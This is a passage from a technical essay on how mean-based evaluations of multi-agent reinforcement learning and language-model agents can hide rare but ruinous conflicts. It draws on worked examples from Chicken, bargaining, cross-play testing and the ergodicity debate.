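Cooperative multi-agent research adopted the idea from there. Gorsane and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on agents that share a goal and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Their recommended protocol reports the interquartile mean with a confidence interval for each set of tasks. They argued that the statistic suits games with a shared reward, where there is only one return to track, and they named their focus on cooperation as a limitation. Applying the protocol to agents with conflicting interests goes beyond what they proposed. Single-agent researchers also still use the statistic. For example, *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for exploring unfamiliar environments by their interquartile means, with 20 seeds for each.

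Suppose 15 of 20 training runs produce agents that share the orchard and collect 200 apples, while the other five produce agents that destroy each other and collect nothing. The mean is 150. The interquartile mean discards the five failures and five of the successes, so it is 200, the same as if every run had succeeded. As long as no more than a quarter of the runs collapse, the severity of the collapse doesn't affect the interquartile mean.

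*R2R2* (2026) reports this effect in practice. It proposes a technique to make learning more stable when an agent reuses its experience intensively. The technique beat existing methods on both the interquartile mean and the ordinary mean, but by a wider margin on the ordinary mean. The paper attributes the difference to catastrophic failures among the older methods, which the interquartile mean masked by dropping the bottom 25% of results. By this account, the interquartile mean understated the benefit of preventing those failures.

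The interquartile mean is still a good measure of typical performance. With ten runs, it keeps one freak result from deciding which of two algorithms usually works better. But it can't show how often agents ruin each other, because trimming the tail removes that evidence. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* makes the general point that trimming the tail to stabilise a mean redefines the metric.

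Failures of whole runs are easy to reveal. *R2R2* reports both statistics, and the gap between them suggests that some runs collapsed. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended plotting the share of runs above each score, which keeps the failures visible. Neither method recovers a rare disaster within an otherwise peaceful run. In Agarwal and colleagues' case study, each run's score was already an average of 100 episodes, so such a disaster would have nearly vanished before any trimming or plotting.

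### The order of averaging

Researchers get the same collective return whether they average over agents or episodes first, because sums can be taken in any order. The order can change the equality score, however, because that score depends on a ratio.

Suppose two agents take turns earning everything, so their returns are (100, 0) in one episode and (0, 100) in the next. Equality calculated within each episode is 0.5, the lowest possible score for two agents with non-negative returns. If the researchers instead average each agent's return over the two episodes first, both agents have 50 and equality is 1, the score for a perfectly fair outcome.

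Current papers differ in whether they calculate social metrics before or after averaging. Gallego defines the metrics on each agent's return in a single episode, and *OpenSocialJax* computes the Gini coefficient within each round of play before averaging. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* first averages each agent's return over many episodes and then calculates the worst-off agent's return and Nash welfare, which rises with both the total and the evenness of the returns.

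Averaging first can be legitimate. In Escape Room, a game in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, at least half of the agents must pull a lever and lose 1 each so that the others can leave through a door and earn 10. Every successful episode is therefore unequal, however considerate the agents are. They can share the burden only by taking turns, so only an average over many episodes can distinguish agents that rotate the job from agents that always leave it to the same ones. Nearly all the successful groups had fixed roles. Agents given a record of who had done well in earlier episodes did share the job, but they earned only about a quarter of the best possible return.

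The same procedure also makes alternating harm look fair. If A drives B out of the orchard in one episode and B drives A out in the next, their returns may also be (100, 0) and (0, 100), which average to 50 each. The equality score computed from those averages is the same for this feud as for an agreement to take turns. Reporting equality both per episode and on averaged returns would at least show that something unusual had happened, because the two results would be far apart.

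Researchers can calculate equality for each episode and then average the scores, or they can average the returns first. The order matters for patterns that recur, but a single disaster barely changes the result either way. Suppose two agents earn 100 each in 999 episodes, and in one further episode A earns 100 and B earns nothing. Equality is 0.9995 if the researchers average the episode scores, and 0.99975 if they average the returns first.

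### How large are current evaluations?

The rule of three lets us compare evaluations by the disaster rates they could have ruled out. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of fast social-dilemma games, used 30 episodes to check how the payoffs of cooperators and defectors depend on the make-up of the group. Tešić and colleagues report that the final phase of the Melting Pot contest evaluated each entry over 80 episodes, except for eight weaker entries, which were evaluated over 20. *OpenSocialJax* gave each language model three seeds per game and ran five rounds of up to 400 steps on each seed. The paper calls these rounds trials, but they count as episodes here because everything in the environment resets after each one.

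| Evaluation | Training runs | Episodes | Disaster rate still possible if none occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenSocialJax*, each model in each game | none (ready-made models) | 15 | 18% |
| Guo and colleagues, payoff check | not applicable | 30 | 9.5% |
| Tešić and colleagues, Melting Pot contest | one entry at a time | 80 | 3.7% |
| *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Cleanup and Harvest | 8 | 160 | 1.9% |
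| Gorsane and colleagues, recommended final test | 10 | 320 per run | 0.9% per run |

The last column uses the exact formula at 95% confidence and assumes independent episodes. That assumption favors *OpenSocialJax*, where the models carry notes from one round to the next. The 160 episodes in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* come from the last 20,000 steps of each of eight training runs, at 1,000 steps per episode, so they are better evidence about the average policy than about any single run's policy.

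None of these researchers set out to find rare conflicts, and their samples are reasonable for comparing average returns. But a group of agents that ruined itself in one episode out of 100 could have gone through any of the first four evaluations without a single disaster. Only the protocol from Gorsane and colleagues, with ten runs of 320 episodes, reaches the 3,000 episodes needed to catch a disaster with a rate of 1 in 1,000. Yet it reduces each run to a single mean, so a disaster would go unreported unless someone searched the raw data, which the protocol calls for researchers to publish.

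Training produces far more episodes than testing. Wei and colleagues trained each method in ten runs of 50,000 episodes and reported learning performance as the average return of the ten runs. Logging the worst episodes would have taken little extra work, and it would have shown what kinds of conflict the agents got into during training. The log would not give the disaster rate of the finished policies, since agents change and experiment as they learn.

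Computing time hardly justifies small samples in simple grid games. Guo and colleagues ran 4,096 copies of Harvest in parallel at about 790,000 steps per second with agents that acted at random. At that speed, 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps take about four seconds, plus the time trained agents need to choose actions. Computing time is a stronger reason for small samples when the agents are language models. *OpenSocialJax* queries each of its five agents separately at every step, for up to 2,000 queries per round and six million in 3,000 rounds.

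## Why might strategic agents fight rarely but ruinously?

An agent that makes a threat usually wants the other side to give in, because carrying out the threat would harm it too. If the other side gives in, the agent has no reason to do any damage. The damage occurs only in an episode where one agent makes a threat, the other refuses, and the first carries it out. Each step may be uncommon, so all three together may be very rare.

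### From threat to harm

Suppose one agent makes a threat in 10% of episodes, the other refuses 5% of those threats, and the first carries out 20% of the threats that meet a refusal. The share of episodes that end in an executed threat is then

$$0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.001,$$

or one in 1,000. These rates are only illustrative, but the payoffs in Clifton's model of extortion give an idea of what they would do to an average. A successful threat moves 5 from the Target to the Threatener, and an executed one costs the Target 10 and the Threatener 2. Threats succeed in 9.5% of episodes without changing the total. Executed threats cost the pair 12 in 0.1% of episodes, which lowers the mean collective return by 0.012. The Target's own mean falls by 0.485, but 0.475 of that is what it hands over when it gives in. Even someone who checked each agent's return separately would learn about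 the extortion and almost nothing about the violence behind it.

The rates also depend on how bad the threat is, since a target has more reason to give in to a worse one. If the harm in Clifton's model were ten times as large and refusals fell from 5% to 0.5%, only one episode in 10,000 would end in an executed threat. The pair would lose 120 in that episode, so the mean loss would still be 0.012.

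### In Chicken, a worse crash improves the average

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses $L$, which is 10 in Clifton's agenda.

The game has three Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In two of them, one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight, so they never crash. In the third, called the *mixed equilibrium*, both choose at random. Suppose the other driver goes straight with probability $q$. The expected payoffs from each choice are

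$$\text{swerve: } -q, \qquad \text{straight: } (1-q) - Lq.$$

A driver is willing to randomize only if the two choices are equally good, so

$$-q = 1 - q - Lq, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{1}{L}.$$

Each driver goes straight with probability $1/L$. They choose independently, so they crash with probability $1/L^2$. Each driver's mean payoff is $-1/L$.

| Cost of a crash to each driver ($L$) | Chance that each goes straight | Chance of a crash | Mean payoff per driver | Games needed for a 95% chance of seeing a crash |
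|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | −0.1 | about 300 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | −0.01 | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | −0.001 | about 3 million |

Making the crash ten times as destructive makes it a hundred times as rare, so the average loss falls to a tenth. Someone who chose among the three games by mean payoff would pick the last, where a crash does a hundred times as much damage as in the first. The drivers do lose less on average in that game. But all of the pair's expected loss comes from crashes, because their payoffs sum to zero in every other outcome, and an evaluator would need millions of games to see a crash.

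### When the mean does register the damage

The result depends on deterrence. A driver in Chicken controls its own risk and takes less of it the more harmful a crash would be. Bargaining under uncertainty can work differently.

Suppose agents A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a fight with probability $p$, and fighting would subtract $a$ from A's payoff. The amount it would subtract from B's payoff is private information, one of Fearon's explanations for war. A knows only that this amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $c$. A demands a share of the prize, and B either accepts the remainder or fights.

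If A demands $p + d$, B is left with $1 - p - d$. With a conflict cost of $b$, B can expect $1 - p - b$ from a fight, so it fights if $b$ is less than $d$. The chance of that is $d/c$, and A's expected payoff is

$$\left(1 - \frac{d}{c}\right)(p + d) + \frac{d}{c}(p - a) = p + d - \frac{d^2 + ad}{c}.$$

A larger demand brings A more if B accepts but makes war more likely. Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives the best compromise, provided that $a$ is less than $c$:

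$$d = \frac{c - a}{2}, \qquad \text{chance of war} = \frac{d}{c} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{a}{c}\right).$$

The chance of war depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If both double, A knows that B has more to lose from war and raises its demand until war is as likely as before. Each war then destroys twice as much, so the average loss doubles, and the mean return fully reflects the increase.

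That holds while the prize is large relative to the costs. Once A demands the whole prize, it cannot ask for more, so higher costs only make B more willing to give in. The table shows both stages of the model for two equally strong agents ($p = 0.5$), with A's cost fixed at a quarter of B's maximum. The loss per war is A's cost plus $d/2$, the average cost of a B that chooses to fight.

| A's cost ($a$) | B's maximum cost ($c$) | A's best demand | Chance of war | Loss per war | Average loss |
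|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.575 | 37.5% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 37.5% | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 1 | 15.6% | 1.05 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 32 | 1 | 1.6% | 8.25 | 0.13 |

The third and last rows have almost the same average loss. In the third row, the agents fight in more than a third of episodes and lose about a third of the prize's value each time they fight. In the last row, they fight in fewer than one episode in 60, but each fight destroys more than eight times the prize's value.

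The average loss is the rate of conflict multiplied by the loss in each conflict. If conflicts become ten times as destructive and stay just as common, the average loss is ten times as large. If they also become ten times rarer, it stays the same, and if they become a hundred times rarer, as in Chicken, it shrinks. The average loss therefore rises with severity unless greater severity makes conflict rarer by at least the same factor. Conflicts that are rare for some other reason may still be missing from a small sample, but the true average loss grows as they become more destructive.

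### Does the prospect of disaster deter real agents?

Language models seem to be more careful when a clash would be catastrophic. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 scenarios, such as arms races and financial crises, each built on a simple two-player game. Both sides cooperated in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and 77% of the Chicken scenarios. The paper suggests that Chicken's catastrophic payoff for mutual aggression deterred even some models that often defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

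But this deterrence was fragile. In another experiment with six of the models, Cobben and colleagues added a message saying that the other party intended to cooperate, which in Chicken meant swerving. Many models responded by going straight, and since both sides received the same assurance, crashes rose from 6% to 26%. They rose to 38% when the text described a binding contract instead of a message. The penalty for crashing was the same as before, but the assurance made going straight look safe to each side.

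Learning algorithms do not always settle on the mixed equilibrium either. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports that when two simple learners train together in Chicken, one learns always to go straight and the other always to swerve, which is an equilibrium without crashes. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports a mean payoff of 0.0 for two simple learners when the penalty for a crash is 100.

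More strategic learners did much worse against each other. Lu and colleagues also tested LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an algorithm that accounts for how its opponent will learn from its actions. In Chicken, LOLA soon began to go straight with high probability, to push the opponent into swerving. It averaged 0.94 against a simple learner, close to the maximum of 1. Against another LOLA agent, it averaged −85.96, which corresponds to crashing about 86% of the time. That average makes the frequent crashes clear, but an evaluator who had tested LOLA only against simple learners would have seen a nearly perfect score.

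Lu and colleagues introduced M-FOS, an algorithm that learns to influence an opponent over many rounds of the opponent's learning. When M-FOS could choose its own starting policy, it averaged 0.5 per round against LOLA, which averaged −1.5. Their combined loss of 1 per round implies a crash in about one round of 200, because the pair loses 200 in a crash and every other outcome sums to zero. M-FOS would have averaged about 1 without the crashes, but 0.5 is better than the 0 it would get if both players always swerved. An evaluator who sampled 100 rounds at that crash rate would have a 61% chance of seeing no crash. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating expected payoffs instead of sampling.

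### Agents with different ideas of fairness

LOLA agents crash because both keep trying to win. Agents can also fight when each is trying to be fair. Stastny and colleagues use the term *normative disagreement* for cases where two parties both aim to cooperate but follow different principles for choosing how to do so.

They tested it with agents that had learned to cooperate separately. One of their algorithms, amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), learns a cooperative policy and a punishing policy, and switches to the punishing one when it classifies the other player's behavior as cheating. The cooperative policy can maximize any measure of group welfare. Stastny and colleagues used the players' total reward and, as an alternative, that total minus a penalty for inequality.

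The most revealing game was a version of the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. The players can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping onto it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Each "disagreement coin" is for one player alone. The pair gets the highest total reward by always taking the cooperation coin. If equality also counts, the pair does best when the disadvantaged player sometimes takes a disagreement coin. A score of 1 below means that the pair did as well as possible by at least one of these two measures, and 0 means that cooperation failed completely.

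| First player aims for | Second player aims for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| highest total | highest total | 0.82 |
| total with less inequality | total with less inequality | 0.95 |
| highest total | total with less inequality | 0.12 |
| total with less inequality | highest total | 0.92 |

The players did well when they shared a principle, but they lost nearly everything when the first aimed for the highest total and the second also cared about inequality. Stastny and colleagues observed that their agents mistook some moves meant to be fair for cheating and punished them. Agents in this game can punish by refusing to collect coins, which leaves both players worse off. Such punishment is close to carrying out a threat, although neither agent set out to exploit the other.

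With the principles swapped, the score was 0.92. This is probably because the advantaged player was now willing to let its partner take an extra coin and the partner never tried to, so neither saw anything to punish. The average across the two arrangements is 0.52, which looks like mediocre cooperation, even though the players cooperated almost perfectly in this arrangement and failed almost completely in the other.

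A failure that is routine for one pair of agents can also be rare in a population. Suppose 99% of agents aim for the highest total, 1% care about inequality too, and they meet at random. About 1% of meetings would be the kind that scored 0.12. The population's mean score would be 0.814, compared with 0.82 if everyone aimed for the highest total.

Stastny and colleagues chose the two principles themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would disagree in practice. In a simpler bargaining game, they also discarded training runs in which agents meant to maximize the total settled on the equal outcome instead. But in that same game, LOLA agents, which had no explicit principle, settled on different outcomes in different training runs and failed to cooperate when the researchers paired them across runs. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate,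 LOLA agents from different runs cooperated without trouble.

Stastny and colleagues built a version of amTFT that accepts either principle and can switch when it detects a disagreement. Making the first player flexible raised the worst pairing's score from 0.12 to 0.91, and making only the second player flexible raised it to 0.69. But a flexible agent always ends up following a stubborn partner's principle, so each side gains by being stubborn, as in Chicken. Two stubborn agents with different principles still fail.

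### Why testing with familiar partners misses this

Researchers often evaluate agents in *self-play*, with the partners they trained with. In *cross-play*, they pair agents that trained separately. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines a cross-play score for two separately trained pairs in games where both agents receive the same reward. The first player of each pair plays with the second player of the other pair, and the score is the average of the two expected returns. This averaging over role assignments is the step that turned scores of 0.12 and 0.92 into 0.52.

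Agents that train together can settle on any convention that works for them, and testing them together (self-play) shows only whether they follow that convention. Suppose ten pairs train separately on Stastny and colleagues' simplest bargaining game, where the players can agree on rewards of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, and get nothing if they disagree. If five pairs settle on each option, every pair agrees in self-play, and the average combined reward is 4.5. If researchers then match the first player from each pair with the second player from every other pair, 50 of the 90 new pairings disagree, and the average falls to 2.

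In Chicken, pairing learners from different training runs can reveal crashes that self-play never produces. When two simple learners train together, one becomes aggressive and the other yields, so they don't crash. Suppose the first player is the aggressive one in half of a large number of runs. Pairing first players with second players from other runs then puts two aggressive drivers together about a quarter of the time. If a crash gives each driver −100, the mean payoff per driver falls from 0 to about −25.

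Copies of a language model can benefit from shared habits in the same way without training together. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model in single-round games without communication. In one game, the players had to choose the same option but preferred different ones. Two copies picked the same option and earned 3 and 2, while the mixed equilibrium would have given each of them 1.2. That success depends on how alike the players are, because a different model might have picked the other option.

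### What recent cross-play tests found

Results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely with the game. *OvercookedV2* (2025) uses a cooking game in which the agents share all rewards. In some kitchen layouts, agents worked as well with separately trained partners as with the partners they trained with. In a layout that forced them to rely on each other, they did well with their training partners, but some pairings of separately trained agents failed entirely. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five training runs succeeded about as often with unfamiliar partners as with familiar ones, so training separately does not always produce incompatible conventions.

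In games with conflicting interests, Cobben and colleagues found that pairs of different language models reached the best total outcome in 57% of scenarios, compared with 63% for a model paired with itself. The rate fell most for the most cooperative models. Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 88% to 67%, mostly because other models exploited it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But mixed pairs did 6 points better than identical ones in games where the two sides preferred different ways of coordinating, because two copies of a model often each chose the option that favored itself. In Chicken, the average differed by less than 1 point between mixed and identical pairs.

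Each model answered without knowing who its opponent was, so Cobben and colleagues could compute these cross-play scores by pairing answers they already had. This is a valid way to score a single decision, but it can't show an argument escalating over several rounds.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, let models react to each other over 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When asked for a choice without any reasoning, three larger open models cooperated in every round of self-play, but a smaller one, Llama-3-8B, nearly always defected. When any of the larger models was paired with Llama-3-8B, its cooperation collapsed. The resulting loss is steady and easy to see in a cross-play average, though it does not appear in a self-play average of the larger models.

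Some methods score higher against other algorithms than in self-play. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) compared algorithms that try to influence what their opponents learn, using a grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two of them, Shaper and M-FOS, each scored about 16 in self-play but only 7.3 and 5.1, respectively, against each other. A third, GS, scored 0 in self-play and 20.2 against Shaper. Evaluators therefore need to test algorithms both in self-play and against other algorithms, since either test can miss a failure that the other reveals.

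Training with varied partners may prevent some of these failures. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents that trained with a mixed pool of partners learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while agents that trained only with one other learner ended up defecting on each other. In the same paper, when two agents that had learned to extort their opponents played each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more. They could learn this way because one bad round in a Prisoner's Dilemma does little harm, but in a game where a single clash ruins both sides, neither would have time to learn from it.

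An evaluator can test how agents treat strangers by pairing agents from different training runs. Wolski and colleagues found that such pairs, all trained with one program, averaged 4.89, while pairs from differently written programs averaged 4.85. They tested only one algorithm in one fully cooperative game, so the agents could not disagree about fairness. They warn that pairings that share an agent are not independent. Ten training runs allow 45 combinations of two runs, but only five with no run in common. If all five were peaceful, up to 45% of such combinations could still be violent, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three.

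Cross-play is better at finding bad pairings than rare disasters within good ones. *OvercookedV2* averages each cross-play score over 500 episodes, so one ruined episode would barely change the score.

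## Would the mean be enough if rewards priced destruction correctly?

The best defence of the mean is that it already counts rare disasters. An expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_i p_i R_i$$

A conflict that destroys 1,000 apples in one episode out of 1,000 lowers the mean by 1, as much as losing one apple in every episode. If the conflict destroyed a million apples, it would lower the mean by 1,000. On this view, a disaster that barely moves the true mean happens too rarely to matter much.

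*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where the mean is enough because the reward weighs accidents properly. A carmaker decides that one accident caused by its self-driving car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Any car that causes accidents more often than once per 100 million miles then has a negative expected return, so the company should keep it off the road, however well it usually drives.

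The *reward hypothesis* is a general version of this defence in reinforcement learning. It holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is true. It starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about a person who ranks gambles over possible histories. The ranking must cover every pair of gambles and contain no cycles. If the person ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. Mixing the same third option into two gambles must never reverse their order, a condition called *independence*. If all four conditions hold, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles in the same order. An evaluator who dreads mutual destruction can then give it a very low utility. The paper adds a fifth condition,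 which limits how past events can affect the value of future ones, so that a sum of step-by-step rewards can express the same ranking.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but not that apples minus fines is that reward. A published mean ranks agents correctly only if four premises hold:

- The rewards include the full harm.
- The test conditions match those of deployment, when people put the agents to use.
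- The evaluator can estimate the expected value.
- Losses in separate episodes simply add up.

### Harm that the rewards leave out

In the commons game, an agent hit by the time-out beam loses only picking time, and the shooter loses a little time chasing and aiming. Perolat and colleagues considered this penalty more realistic than the fines in earlier experiments with people, because it affects play and not just the scores. But it also limits the damage a fight can do. Rewards in the orchard are never negative, so the worst fight in the two-agent example can only reduce the collective return from 200 to 0.

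The fine of 50 in Cleanup is a larger loss, but the target can earn it back by eating apples. Even a stripped patch in the commons game recovers at the next reset. Neither game contains a loss that outlasts the episode, so the mean return in either can't reflect permanent damage.

Designers could add a large penalty for destruction, but some harms are hard to express as rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, discuss the instruction to always remain able to return to the starting state. This instruction concerns what is still possible, while ordinary rewards depend on what happens. A designer who knows a single environment well can list every state with no way back and penalize it, but Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward function can express the instruction in every environment. Conflict raises the same difficulty. If two agents get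 into a position where either could wreck the orchard at any moment, their situation has become more dangerous, even though they are still collecting the same number of apples.

A realistic penalty also makes the expected value harder to estimate, as in the earlier example of the million-point penalty. Uesato and colleagues note that a sample mean converges quickly when returns lie within tight bounds, but a catastrophic loss falls outside them. In their example, a carmaker would need at least 100 million miles of test driving to be reasonably confident that its car was safe enough.

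### The probabilities come from the test

The probability of each outcome, and so the expected value, depends on which other agents an agent meets. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, one program controls all ten agents during evaluation, so the mean describes a world where every agent runs that program.

Suppose an agent and its partner ruin each other in one episode out of 1,000 if they trained together, but in one out of 10 if they are strangers, and that each ruin costs 1,000. A test with familiar partners gives an expected loss of 1 per episode. If a tenth of the partners in deployment are strangers, the expected loss is

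$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100 = 10.9.$$

The test understates the loss by a factor of almost 11, even with the right penalty and unlimited data. An evaluator could correct the figure by reweighting the results, but only if they are broken down by kind of partner.

The partners may also change after the test. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that an agent with a fixed policy may earn different rewards as the agents around it learn. Skalse and Abate raise a similar concern that simulations may understate real-world risks. They suggest training agents to avoid both unsafe states and states from which they could quickly enter one.

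### When ruin ends everything

Adding up the losses from separate episodes assumes there will be a next episode. Suppose two agents plan 10,000 interactions. Each interaction earns 1, except for a 0.1% chance of ruin, which earns nothing and prevents all further interactions. The mean for a single interaction is 0.999, and multiplying it by 10,000 gives a predicted total of 9,990.

But the agents earn the reward from interaction $k$ only if they have avoided ruin in all $k$ interactions so far, which has a probability of $0.999^k$. The true expected total is therefore

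$$\sum_{k=1}^{10{,}000} 0.999^k = 0.999 \times \frac{1 - 0.999^{10{,}000}}{0.001} \approx 999,$$

about a tenth of the prediction. The agents have an even chance of ruin by interaction 693, and only about one pair in 22,000 completes the plan. Planning 20,000 interactions would double the prediction but add almost nothing to the true total.

Resetting the environment after each episode hides this. An evaluator who runs 10,000 separate episodes will see about ten ruins and a total of about 9,990, because each reset restores the agents and the orchard without subtracting anything from the total.

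A defender of the mean can correctly reply that 999 is also an expected value. The evaluator averaged over single episodes instead of the whole deployment, and gave ruin a reward of 0 instead of subtracting the future rewards it prevented. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to fix this, the *absorbing state*, which an agent can never leave. If ruined agents stayed in one and earned nothing for the rest of the planned 10,000 interactions, the average total would be the right one.

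However, nobody can recover that total from the mean per episode alone:

| Agents | Mean per interaction | Mean × 10,000 | True expected total | Penalty per ruin that would correct the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn 0.999 every time, never ruined | 0.999 | 9,990 | 9,990 | none needed |
| Earn 1, ruined in 1 of 10,000 | 0.9999 | 9,999 | 6,321 | 3,678 |
| Earn 1, ruined in 1 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 9,990 | 999 | 899 |
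| Earn 1, ruined in 1 of 100 | 0.99 | 9,900 | 99 | 98 |

The agents in the first and third rows have the same mean reward per interaction, but their expected totals differ by a factor of ten. So even an evaluator who cares only about expected values has to know how often the agents are ruined. A designer also can't solve the problem by choosing one penalty for all agents, because agents that rarely ruin each other have more future rewards to lose.

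Several losses can also do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms, even when no single loss is ruinous. A group with a reserve of 60 apples can survive one loss of 50 but not two in a row. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a plain sum of rewards is enough only for preferences that satisfy a condition called *additivity* as well as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If an evaluator considers the second loss worse than the first, their preferences violate additivity.

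### Time averages and ensemble averages

Researchers who study this problem distinguish the *ensemble average*, taken over many copies of a process at one moment, from the *time average*, taken over one copy as time passes. A process is *ergodic* if the two are equal.

Baumann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, where people permanently wreck the robot on about one trip in 100. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

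This example still doesn't require giving up expected values, because an evaluator who takes them over a long enough period will see the danger. Without replacement robots, the direct route has the higher expected total for up to 22 trips, after which the safe route does. Baumann and colleagues also prove that the two averages eventually agree if a process can settle in only one set of states and does not cycle through them in a fixed rhythm. For a robot on the direct route, the only such state is destruction, so both averages eventually fall to zero.

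The second example is harder for a defender of the mean to answer. A player starts with 100 and bets everything on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The expected amount grows by 5% per round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but three of the four are below 100. One head and one tail multiply the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. The mean keeps growing only because a shrinking minority of players win enormous amounts. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) simulated ten players for 1,000 rounds, and all of them lost money. A longer horizon makes the mean more misleading. Agents could face the same problem if damage carried over from one episode to the next and the orchard regrew in proportion to what was left.

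The coin game comes from *ergodicity economics*, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) argues that expected wealth generally does not reflect what happens to a person over time, and proposes that people instead optimize how their wealth changes. For repeated bets like those in the coin game, that means maximizing the long-run growth rate.

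Many economists reject the programme's claims to have corrected their field. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows that in a standard investment problem, maximizing growth gives the same answer as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, which is a special case of expected utility. In the coin game, the expected logarithm is highest if the player bets a quarter of the money each round, and the money then typically grows by about 0.6% per round. Maximizing an expected value can therefore lead to caution if the right quantity is averaged.

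*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) argues that expected utility needs no assumption about averages over time, since it applies even to a one-time decision. The paper also shows that growth can be a poor guide. In its example, a person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A divides the person's wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving less than half a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 every round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of dividing it by $10^{200{,}000}$. B has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, and virtually everyone would choose it. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because B's rare loss is so extreme. The problem is worse if ruin leaves exactly nothing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and the growth criterion would therefore reject any agent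 with any chance of ruin.

Ergodicity economics remains disputed. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe it as traditional growth optimization with a new metaphysical justification. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in their *Reply*, answer that this criticism rests on a theoretical misunderstanding and that laboratory experiments support predictions that differ from those of expected utility. But the critics don't defend judging a long series by a single round. According to *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), betting once is a different decision from betting 50 or 100 times, "and economists know this".

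### Two systems with the same mean

A *risk-neutral* evaluator cares only about the expected return, not how much returns vary. If all four premises hold, such an evaluator could rank the agents by their true mean returns alone. But the people who have to live with the agents may not be risk-neutral.

Suppose system A collects 199.8 apples in every episode, while system B collects 200 in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and none in the remaining one. Both have a mean of 199.8. Economists call someone *risk-averse* if each additional apple is worth less to them than the one before. Rothschild and Stiglitz would describe B as A with added noise that averages zero, so every risk-averse person prefers A.

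Risk aversion can also reverse a ranking of games by mean return. In Chicken, making the penalty for a crash ten times as large made crashes a hundred times as rare, so the game with the worst crashes had the highest mean return. If the harm people suffer from a crash grows faster than the square of the penalty, the game with the mildest crashes has the lowest expected harm from crashes.

Ordinary rewards can't express risk aversion. Skalse and Abate consider two reward functions that rank all conceivable histories in the same order by total discounted reward. They prove that, for the discount factors researchers normally use, one set of totals must be a simple rescaling of the other. This rules out all the standard risk-averse utility functions. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, which a step-by-step reward doesn't take into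 account. Bowling and colleagues point out that a designer can get around this by adding the missing information to the state, but someone then has to redesign the environment and decide how much risk aversion to build in.

Some common preferences don't fit any utility function. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people take the second. If $u$ is the utility of each prize, the first choice implies

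$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and the second implies the opposite. These people will pay a lot to remove a 1% chance of disaster entirely, but much less to reduce a large risk by one percentage point.

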